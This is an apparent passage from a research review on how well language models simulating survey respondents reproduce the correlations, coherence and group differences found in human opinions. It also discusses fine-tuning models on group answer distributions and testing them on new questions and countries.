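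Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21 value items of the European Social Survey in 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven values, because some neighbouring values were too similar to separate. The items had metric but not scalar invariance across countries, so it is safer to compare how values relate to one another than to compare national averages. Researchers who test language models, however, usually compare answers one question at a time.

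The evidence for the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire is weaker. Iurino and Saucier (2020) could not confirm its five-foundation structure across 27 countries. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), with data from 30 societies, found that five foundations at least described the answers better than rival groupings did. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) rewrote the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. The new version measured the foundations more reliably and predicted other attitudes better. The links between foundations also differed from one culture to another, so no single pattern of correlations can serve as the human standard.

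### Verdicts without reasons

People's answers to moral questions can correlate as a theory predicts even if they can't defend those answers. For *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), a much-cited manuscript that never appeared in a journal, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories to test how well they could defend their verdicts. In one story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called this wrong and cited dangers such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they simply knew it was wrong. Haidt called this state moral dumbfounding. The students defended their answers better when asked whether a man may steal a drug to save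 his dying wife.

The students may have had reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people tended not to believe the siblings' act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Others thought breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

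But people may agree with a reason that someone else offers without having based their verdict on it. *Reasons or Rationalizations* (McHugh et al., 2020) therefore used a stricter test. Participants counted as having a reason based on harm only if they mentioned it unprompted, endorsed it, and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did all three, and dumbfounding reappeared. This test is demanding, because a person can sincerely object to a risk in one setting and overlook it in another. The stories also remove the considerations that people normally rely on, so the results don't show that most everyday verdicts lack reasons. They do suggest that people often don't apply their reasons consistently across cases, which a moral framework would require them to do.

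### A standard for simulated publics

A faithful simulation of a public would therefore be only loosely coherent. It would keep the patterns that exist in people's opinions, but one opinion would not nearly determine the rest, as it does for Converse's ideologues. Models may tend to make opinions too coherent because they learn from text, and Converse guessed that less than 1% of people ever comment publicly on politics.

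A simulation can also have the right correlations for the wrong reason. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found simulated publics more coherent than real ones. They also point out that random answers pull every correlation towards zero. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.5 among simulated respondents who always give the same answers, and at 0.2 among people. Adding noise until the reliability of each answer falls to 0.4 lowers the simulated correlation to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the human one. But if people's reliability is 0.8, the simulated respondents change their answers far more often than people do. To detect this, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions twice. The reliability measured for people is a minimum, because some people really change their minds between interviews.

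Coherence varies within a population, so a simulation can match the average correlation between answers and still misrepresent particular groups. If it gave well-informed partisans and people with little interest in politics the same moderate coherence, it could match the national average while making the partisans too inconsistent and the less interested people too consistent.

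## Whether simulated populations hold opinions together as people do

Researchers can simulate a public by describing a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, having the model answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeating this for many people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the early case for this in *Out of One, Many*, which simulated American voters with OpenAI's GPT-3. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, list the four criteria that Argyle and colleagues set. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text. The responses should fit the person in the prompt, and they should follow naturally from the prompt in form and tone. The fourth criterion, pattern correspondence, requires ideas, demographic traits and behaviour to be related to one another as they are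 in human data. Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3 reproduced such relations, including complex correlations between political attitudes.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) challenged this optimism in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), they found that simulated samples matched people's average answers but differed in how strongly the answers depended on people's traits. For example, if half the population attends church, approval of a policy might be 60% among people who never attend and 40% among those who do, while a simulation gives 80% and 20%. Average approval is 50% in both cases.

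Since then, several teams have compared the correlations themselves. Some found almost no trace of the human pattern, and others found that models reproduce it but greatly exaggerate it.

### Correlations between group averages

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a model answer as ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. The first was persona prompting, or describing the person in the prompt, for instance as someone born and raised in Germany. The second was OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned (trained further) on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where members of one group answer questions. Both methods used the same small model, Phi-3-mini.

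Fine-tuning brought the marginal distributions of the model's answers to the 193 World Values Survey questions closer to people's for all ten groups, and it did better than persona prompting for eight of them. Persona prompts often reduced a group to a single stereotyped answer, while the fine-tuned models' answers often varied more than people's.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the answers to different questions went together. Because they had drawn every answer in a separate conversation, they correlated the averages of groups instead of the answers of individuals. The following invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how this works with four groups:

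| | Germans | Americans | Latin Americans | Middle Easterners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God is important | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Groups that consider God more important accept abortion less, and the correlation between the two rows is −0.93. Williams and colleagues calculated such a correlation across all ten groups for every pair of questions. They excluded 18 questions whose answers have no order, leaving 175 questions and 15,225 pairs. They did this once with the survey data and once for each steering method, and measured how similar the lists of correlations were. They repeated the comparison with the questions combined into 12 topics.

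| | Similarity to the human pattern, questions | Similarity, topics | Typical error, questions | Typical error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 | 0.638 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 | 0.679 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.849 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

OpinionGPT matched the distribution of answers to each question better than persona prompting did, but it was worse at reproducing which questions go together, and neither method came close to the human pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT may have done worse because it trains a separate add-on for each group, and these can diverge from one another, whereas persona prompting uses one model for all groups.

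This test has considerable limits. Phi-3-mini is far smaller than the leading models, and each correlation is based on only ten averages from overlapping groups. A model that misplaced just the Middle Eastern group could get thousands of pairs wrong.

Group averages also correlate much more strongly than individual people's answers usually do. Shuffling ten numbers at random produces correlations that average 0 and have a mean square of 1/9. Since the error for the shuffled averages was 0.849, the human correlations must have had a typical size of √(0.849² − 1/9) = 0.78. The test therefore mainly shows whether a model ranks the groups correctly on question after question. A model could pass it even if each simulated German answered at random around the German average. To test whether individual simulated people are coherent, researchers need several answers from each of them.

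### Simulated individuals who follow the party line

Bang and colleagues built such individuals from the profiles of real respondents in three American surveys. In the first, 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 respondents and 12 questions on subjects including abortion and sexual morality, crime, and free speech. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

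Each prompt gave a real person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and the model answered the survey as that person. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, answered all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol answered the first. In the table, a value of 1 means the same as among people, and a range covers the three surveys.

| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
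| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Variation within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two separate groups of real people in the same way, all the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.20. The simulated publics' opinions are therefore far too orderly, like those of a population of what Converse would have called ideologues.

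This is partly because Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately, so only the profile connected a simulated person's answers. Party and ideology are the most politically informative parts of that profile. When two opinions are linked only through party, exaggerating each one's link to party also exaggerates the correlation between them. For instance, if party explains 5% of the variation in each opinion, each has a correlation of √0.05 ≈ 0.22 with party, and the two have a correlation of 0.22² ≈ 0.05 with each other. If a model triples party's share to 15%, the correlation between the opinions also triples, to 0.15.

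Factors other than party also connect real people's opinions. Two Democrats may differ on both abortion and free speech because one is religious, but the profiles did not mention religion. In six of the seven model-survey combinations, the simulation exaggerated party's share of the variation more than it exaggerated the correlations. This suggests that party accounted for connections in the simulation that have other sources among real people.

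GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, so its earlier answers could influence later ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the model's effect from the procedure's. Gemma was more extreme than Qwen on most measures, although the two are similar in size and answered in the same way.

Correcting the distribution of answers to each question does not fix the correlations between questions. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to each question until Democrats, independents and Republicans each had the same answer distribution as in a separate sample of real people. This removed the excess gap between the parties, but the correlations still differed from the human ones more than those of a second human sample did.

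### Random answers and stable differences

To weaken the correlations between a simulated public's opinions, researchers have raised the temperature so that the model gives its less likely answers more often, reminded the model that people hold mixed views, or given each simulated person a life story. These methods work, but they do so by making each simulated person less consistent from one interview to the next.

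The ten-day survey shows the trade-off. The figures below are for Qwen, after the adjustment to each party's answer distributions. The first two columns are scaled so that the human value is 1. The last column measures how far the whole set of correlations is from the human set, so lower is better.

| | Correlation between unrelated issues | Test-retest reliability | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
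| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Reminder that people hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.52 |
| Profile only, made consistent | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| Stable personal differences | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| Second human sample | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Raising the temperature reduces the correlation error but makes the simulated people less reliable. They were only about half as reliable as real people to begin with, and the higher temperature reduced this to a third. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With the usual remedies, simulated respondents switched in 15 to 18% of cases, so a researcher who interviewed them twice would report about twice as much change of opinion as really occurs. When Bang and colleagues forced the original personas to answer consistently, the excess correlation returned in full,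 because nearly all the personas in a party then gave the same answers.

This account fits Qwen better than Gemma. Gemma's simulated people were already about as reliable as real ones, and raising the temperature hardly changed their reliability or the excess correlation.

Bang and colleagues' own remedy gives simulated people lasting differences from their party. The researchers add three randomly drawn traits to each person's prompt: how closely the person follows politics; how important the person finds six values adapted from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and self-direction; and whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than like-minded people on each issue. People who follow politics closely have no such deviations on issues, while those who rarely follow it have many. One simulated strong Democrat, for instance, rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative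 than his political allies on climate but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

The researchers then sharpen each person's answer distribution by raising every probability to a power and rescaling:

new p_i = p_i^(1/0.15) / Σ p_j^(1/0.15).

If a simulated person would say yes with 60% probability and no with 40%, sharpening changes these to about 94% and 6%. The chance of the same answer in two interviews rises from 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 to about 0.88. People still differ from one another, because those with different deviations lean towards different answers.

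To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues set the reliability of each to 90% of the human level. Their method then had the lowest correlation error with both open models on all three surveys. With Qwen on the ten-day survey, its error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. The smallest gap was with Gemma on the federal spending survey, 0.54 against 0.60. The method still has considerable error, since a second human sample would have an error of 1.10 on the ten-day survey and 0.26 on the federal spending survey. With GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answers the researchers could not sharpen, the method did better or worse than the alternatives depending on how the researchers adjusted the marginals.

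Adding random information about hobbies and routines did not help, so the improvement didn't come from longer prompts. Specifying how a person deviated from their party on particular issues reduced the error with both models. Adding value priorities, which come closest to moral principles, reduced it with Qwen but increased it with Gemma. Deviations affected only the issues that the prompt named, so a simulated person made more conservative than other Democrats on climate and taxes did not become more conservative on other issues. The method thus produces a more realistic mixture of positions, but only by specifying where each person departs from the party. It doesn't give the model a principle from which to work out the person's other positions.

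Simulated people also reacted too strongly to arguments. In the federal spending survey, some respondents first read a news-style text on a topic such as crime or terrorism. This changed real people's answers on that topic by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's original personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the personas with stable differences.

### A comparison with pure statistics

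A simulation can have fairly realistic correlations even if the model has learned nothing about how people think. To see how much a model adds, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 language models with a statistical method that does not use the meaning of the questions. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with work and their own performance. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees and filled in the questionnaire as each of them. Each profile gave 11 details, such as age, education and whether the person was a manager.

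The statistical method is called a Gaussian copula. It uses only the answer distribution of each question and a table of how strongly the questions correlate, not the text of the questions. For each artificial respondent, a computer draws 68 numbers from bell curves, linked so that they correlate as the real answers do. It then converts each number into an answer according to its rank among the numbers for that question. If 30% of real people chose 1 and 20% chose 2, the lowest 30% of the numbers become 1, the next 20% become 2, and so on.

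Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons with the human data into a score from 0 to 1: the answer distributions, the correlations, how closely answers to questions on the same subject agree, the differences between groups, and an indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement. For fairness, they gave the copula only the answers of the other 163 employees.

| | Overall score | Correlations only |
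|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.923 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.824 | 0.805 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Each question drawn independently | 0.444 | 0.011 |

The best model was about level with the copula, and the other 36 scored lower. Which of the two ranks first depends on how the comparisons are weighted, and with more weight on group differences and the indirect effect, the best model leads by 0.80 to 0.70. The test also favours the copula, because it needs 163 completed questionnaires and the models were given none. Producing roughly the right correlations from a profile and the wording of the questions is an achievement. But a method with no access to meaning can score as high, so a high score can't show that a model understands why the answers go together.

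Individual simulated respondents also show errors that the overall score doesn't capture. A simple classifier could separate each model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, and the models' answers were again too coherent. Psychologists use a standard ratio to check whether two scales measure different things, such as doing one's assigned tasks and helping out beyond them. Real employees' answers failed this check for 33% of the pairs of scales, and the models' answers for 67% on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a detailed profile to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly.

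Two of their results differ from those of Bang and colleagues. Most of the models gave answers at least as stable as people's when asked again, so simulated respondents are not always unreliable. The models also did not exaggerate group differences on average. When the researchers switched a profile between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing the gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference. Models may exaggerate differences between political parties more than differences between job titles because people define parties largely by their opinions. The questions were about work, though, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral opinions.

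### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers should be the group most likely to give answers that reflect explicit moral frameworks. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their stated views on 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of the profession. The questions cover ethics, politics and religion as well as more technical subjects. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, answered as each philosopher, given details such as specialisation, interests and university.

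Real philosophers disagreed more than simulated ones. The variance of their answers to a question was on average 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. The models did worst on questions about religion, logic and applied ethics, and made some of their largest errors on capital punishment and the existence of God.

The models tied philosophers' views too closely to their specialisms, and seem to have given them the views that someone might guess from their job description. Sometimes the connection was real. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 captured this well. Specialists in ancient philosophy were also 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the difference averaged 69 points in the models' answers. Four models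 made specialists in the philosophy of biology much more likely to believe that personal identity is biological, a connection that was not significant in the survey.

Shi and Haupt also compared which views go together among real and simulated philosophers. Real philosophers who think that everything is physical, for example, tend to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52). The similarity between the human and simulated patterns was very low, with no model exceeding 0.16 in either of the two versions of the figure they report. The main division among real philosophers spanned questions in logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, while in the answers of GPT-4o and Claude it was concentrated in questions on one or two topics, such as consciousness. This suggests that the models connected questions that sound alike more readily than questions with a less obvious philosophical link.

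But this low figure doesn't count fully against the models, because the human data are sparse. The philosophers answered only 19% of the questions on average. If answering one question made a philosopher no more or less likely to answer another, only about 277 × 0.19² = 10 people would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation based on ten people has a random error of about 0.33. If the true correlations had a typical size of 0.2, even a perfect simulation would reach a similarity of only about 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.33²) = 0.5. The evidence that models exaggerate the influence of specialisation is stronger, because Shi and Haupt could check it against the larger survey.

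The researchers also tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Each of the 3,434 training examples paired a philosopher's actual position, as the preferred response, with its opposite. Afterwards, the overall spread of weak and strong correlations between views was much closer to the human one. However, the model barely improved at reproducing which views go together, with the similarity between its pattern of correlations and the philosophers' rising only from 0.064 to 0.083. On 15 questions, it now gave every philosopher the same answer.

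### Predicting one opinion from another

The most favourable result comes from Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They suspected that earlier successes, including that of Argyle and colleagues, might be partly due to similarity between the questions. It is easy to guess that a person who wants stricter background checks for gun buyers also wants other gun controls, but guessing that person's views on climate policy takes more knowledge of society. Ma and Powell therefore had 376 Americans rate 64 statements on widely different subjects. In their sample, the belief that more guns are bad for society correlated at 0.58 with support for government action on climate change.

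They then told GPT-4o how someone had rated one statement and had it predict the same person's rating of another, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did this for every ordered pair of statements and every possible rating of the first, which made 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the five given ratings and the model's five predictions. These correlations followed the human ones closely, with a similarity of 0.77. The similarity was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little resemblance in meaning.

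GPT-4o's correlations were also far too extreme. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and were mostly moderate, while the model's clustered near −1 and 1. Much of this difference probably arises because the model's correlations were calculated from a single best guess for each rating of the first statement. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that people who rated the first statement 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would rate the second 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. These predictions are cautious, but their correlation with the given ratings is 0.95. Real people who gave the first statement a 5 would give the second anything from 1 to 5, and this variation, which the best guesses leave out, lowers the human correlation. Ma and Powell tried sampling repeated answers and asking for probabilities, but neither added much variation.

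They also had GPT-4o predict the 376 real people's answers from eight of their other answers. When those eight answers were to the statements most similar in meaning, GPT-4o predicted the exact rating in 45.2% of cases, compared with 49.6% for a statistical model trained on the human data and 29.4% for chance. When the eight statements were dissimilar, GPT-4o reached 41.9% and the statistical model 45.5%. Both times, GPT-4o achieved more than three quarters of the statistical model's improvement over chance.

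For 14 of the 64 statements, the dissimilar statements predicted people's answers better than the similar ones did. GPT-4o's predictions for these 14 were also slightly more accurate when it was given the dissimilar statements (42.2% against 40.8%), so it was not just repeating the answer to the most similar question. However, it tended to overestimate the connection between similar statements that people treat as fairly separate, much as the simulated philosophers' views clustered by topic.

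### Too little structure and too much

Some of the apparent conflict disappears once one separates two questions: whether a model connects the right opinions, and whether it connects them as strongly as people do. In this invented example, each model gets one of the two right:

| Correlation between | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Opinions A and C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
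| Opinions B and C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average strength | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to the human pattern | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 makes every connection three times too strong, but this doesn't lower its similarity score because the order and relative spacing of the connections are right. Ma and Powell's GPT-4o closely resembles this model. Model 2 has the right amount of structure but in the wrong places, as does the fine-tuned Llama to some degree. The exaggerated correlations Bang and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the high similarity Ma and Powell found.

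The low similarity in the study by Williams and colleagues comes from a different test. Their model had to place ten groups correctly relative to one another on every question, while GPT-4o had to judge what one opinion suggests about another. A model can correctly link opposition to gun control with a tendency to oppose climate policy and still misplace Germans relative to Latin Americans on worry about corruption. Phi-3-mini is also much weaker than GPT-4o, and nobody has yet given a leading model the same test with the same ten groups.

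GPT-4o's similarity to the human pattern was 0.77 for the American public in Ma and Powell's study and below 0.1 for philosophers in Shi and Haupt's. Both studies included GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the data, since all of Ma and Powell's respondents rated every statement, which reduces the random error of a correlation to about 0.05. The prompts also differed. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o one of a person's opinions and asked about another. Shi and Haupt gave it a professional profile, so any connection between two views had to come from what the profile suggested about each.

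When a model simulates an individual from demographic and political traits alone, the prompt leaves out most of what makes that person's views differ from those of others with the same traits, and the model tends to fill the gap with what is typical of the group. Adding the person's real answers to the prompt supplies some of the missing information. It is less clear how much those answers help on moral questions, because Ma and Powell's statements covered American public life in general, where party and ideology link many opinions that no moral principle connects.

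## Whether a model fine-tuned on a group's answers predicts its answers to new questions

When a prompt describes someone only as a 45-year-old Republican, the model has to infer the rest. Researchers can instead fine-tune the model on answers that groups have given, then test it on held-out questions. This comes closer to testing for a moral framework than matching known answers does, because a framework should also yield positions on new questions.

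How much a good result means depends on what is new in the test. New questions from a familiar survey are the easiest case, because they may closely resemble the training questions. In a test on a new topic, the model might have to predict answers about medical ethics after training on answers about guns. A test with new groups checks whether the model can use a group label it never saw in training, which it may do without extending any group's principles to new questions.

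Researchers can train one model on many groups, naming the group in each prompt, or train a separate model for each group. A single model can learn about a question from every group's answers, and researchers can change the group named in the prompt to see whether the model's predictions change. The largest studies of training on survey answers use a single model, so they don't show how well a model trained on one group alone would do. OpinionGPT has a separate add-on for each group, but the add-ons learned from Reddit posts, not survey answers.

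### Training on 22 American groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions, each showing how one group answered one question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel. The other 133, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Each of the 22 groups is defined by one trait, such as being Hindu, voting Democrat or living in the South.

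During training, the model sees a prompt that names the group and asks the question, and its probabilities for the answer letters gradually move towards the group's real answer distribution. The training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the share of the group that chose option i and q_i is the model's probability for it. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose.

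In the earlier invented example, 70% of the group say that easy access to guns contributes a great deal to gun violence, and 10% choose each of the other three options. A model that predicts 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gets the majority answer right, but its divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.97) + 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.45 for a guess of 25% each. If the model lowers the 97% to 85% and divides the rest equally, the divergence drops to 0.07. An overconfident model can therefore remove most of its divergence just by becoming less confident.

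Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and tested them on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on the General Social Survey. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers, so lower is better.

| | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
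| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Predicting an equal share for every option would give a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 46%, though the averages in the table show a cut of 32 to 40%. The reduction on the General Social Survey was about the same, so the models had not just learned the habits of Pew's question writers.

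The remaining gap is large. When the researchers redrew people at random from the same group, the new sample's answers on OpinionQA were only 0.031 from the original ones, a third of the best model's distance. More data would narrow the gap slowly, since models achieved about three quarters of the improvement with a quarter of the training data. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data as SubPOP, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07.

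The improvement also varied by topic. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell by 67% on trust in science but by only 24% on guns. One training poll was partly about scientists, and none was mainly about guns. But the distance fell by only 31% on gender and leadership, which had its own training poll. Most of the test polls are older than the training polls, so the models were largely predicting earlier opinions from later ones, while a pollster would want to do the reverse.

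Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and the human floor for groups not used in training, such as the over-65s, Catholics and the very conservative, and 47% for the 22 training groups. Suh and colleagues take this as strong generalisation to new groups. But the training data still included people over 65, as women, Protestants or Republicans. The gains would also be similar for both sets of groups if most of what the model learned applied to everybody.

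Suh and colleagues checked whether the group label affects the model's answers. They compared a group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. If the model uses the label, the gap should be larger when the two groups differ more. The fine-tuned model showed this pattern for education, although it was trained on only two of the six education groups. The model without fine-tuning did not. The label therefore affects the fine-tuned model's answers, but the check doesn't measure how much of the overall improvement depends on it.

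### Naming the wrong country

Fine-tuning can improve a model's score a lot without teaching it anything about how groups differ. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would allow some practice, and the model predicts 99% for both before fine-tuning. On OpinionQA's alignment score, it gets 0.71 for the first group and 0.31 for the second, an average of 0.51. If fine-tuning teaches the model only that people usually disagree about such practices, it might predict 50% for both groups. Its average score would then rise to 0.80, even though it makes the same prediction for two groups that are 40 points apart.

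In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with the same kind of loss on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries. They then tested the models on new questions, new countries and both at once. They also ran a control that helps to show whether the models' answers depend on the country named in the prompt. They replaced the country in each test prompt with another drawn at random, but still compared the model's answer with the original country's results.

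The next table shows the results for new questions in the 46 training countries. The scores are 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of the improvement that remained when the prompt named the wrong country.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, right country | Fine-tuned, wrong country | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.583 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 95% |
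| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 | 89% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.654 | 0.777 | 0.751 | 79% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.658 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 83% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.754 | 65% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.738 | 0.781 | 0.760 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.756 | 33% |

About nine tenths of Llama 3 8B Instruct's gain from fine-tuning did not depend on which country the prompt named, compared with a third for the base version of the same model. The shares differ so much mainly because the models started from different levels. Naming the right country instead of a wrong one accounted for between 0.009 and 0.026 of the gain for every model. The rest of the gain was larger for models that had performed worse before fine-tuning, and all seven ended at a similar level.

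Cao and colleagues report that naming the wrong country reduced performance by an average of 16.7%, which they see as a sign that the models had become more sensitive to culture. But their published scores, averaged over all the tests, fall by only about 0.026, or 3%.

The country's name mattered more on questions that the model had trained on. When Llama 3 8B Instruct answered these for eight African countries that were new to it, the right name raised its score by 0.055 (0.881 against 0.826), compared with 0.021 for new questions in familiar countries. The model may have learned how similar countries answered those questions without learning an outlook it could apply to new ones. But countries may also differ less on the new questions, which would make the name matter less there.

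Reordering the answer options reduced the model's score on the new questions from 0.777 to 0.753, a slightly larger drop than naming the wrong country caused. The drop is small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning, as Cao and colleagues note, but it suggests that the model partly learned how answers are usually distributed across positions in a list.

The control may understate what the models know about countries, because a randomly chosen country can resemble the right one. If the prompt names the Netherlands instead of Germany, much of what the model knows about German opinion will still improve its score. Judging the loss of 0.021 properly would require making the same swap in the human data, to see how closely a random country's real answers match the right country's. The part of the gain shared across countries may also reflect some knowledge of opinion, though not of any particular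 group. For example, a model may have learned that people almost everywhere say family is important to them. Still, the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, so they missed some real national differences.

A bigger limitation for moral frameworks is that all the new questions in these tests were about politics, such as people's interest in it and their views of different kinds of government. Cao and colleagues used the 35 questions on religion and ethical norms, including whether homosexuality and divorce can be justified, for validation, meaning the checks researchers make while still adjusting a model. They published no scores for these questions, so their results don't show whether a model trained on a country's other answers can predict its moral ones.

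### What one temperature setting can achieve

The wrong-country control separates what the model learned about a particular country from everything else, but it doesn't separate knowledge of what people in general think about an issue from a habit of spreading answers out. A comparison in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) does separate these two. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to match the American public's overall answers to OpinionQA questions, without group labels. On new questions, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before this training.

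Jo also tested the model without fine-tuning, changing only its temperature and using the same setting for all questions. A higher temperature flattens every distribution but can't change which answer is most likely. At a temperature of 3, for instance, a prediction of 96% and 4% becomes 74% and 26%. The best single setting reduced the distance to 0.17. Changing one number that contains no information about guns, religion or any other topic therefore gave more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. The rest must come from learning something about the questions themselves, such as which answers are more popular.

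The results of Suh and colleagues also show how much the score depends on how a model spreads its probability across the answers. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than an equal split, because it put most of its probability on one letter. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.109, almost the same as the fine-tuned base version's 0.106. When they trained the base version only on each group's most popular answer, without the percentages, its distance was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 it got from a prompt alone.

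To test transfer between topics, Jo sorted a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, trained a model on each one and tested it on the others. Predictions improved for nearly every pair of topics. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture around technology (online dating, for example) after training on technology. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related.

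But the simpler explanation also fits the improvement in almost everything, because a model that has learned to spread out its answers will do better on any topic. The differences between topics are better evidence of real transfer, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much a change of temperature alone would have improved each topic. Two of the three largest gains involve trust in institutions, so the model may just have been especially bad at that topic before fine-tuning.

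Jo also found that after training on opinion polls, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was less certain of its answers. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interfered with how the model handles letters in general. Giving some probability to every option makes sense for a poll, but it is a handicap on a test where each question has one correct answer.

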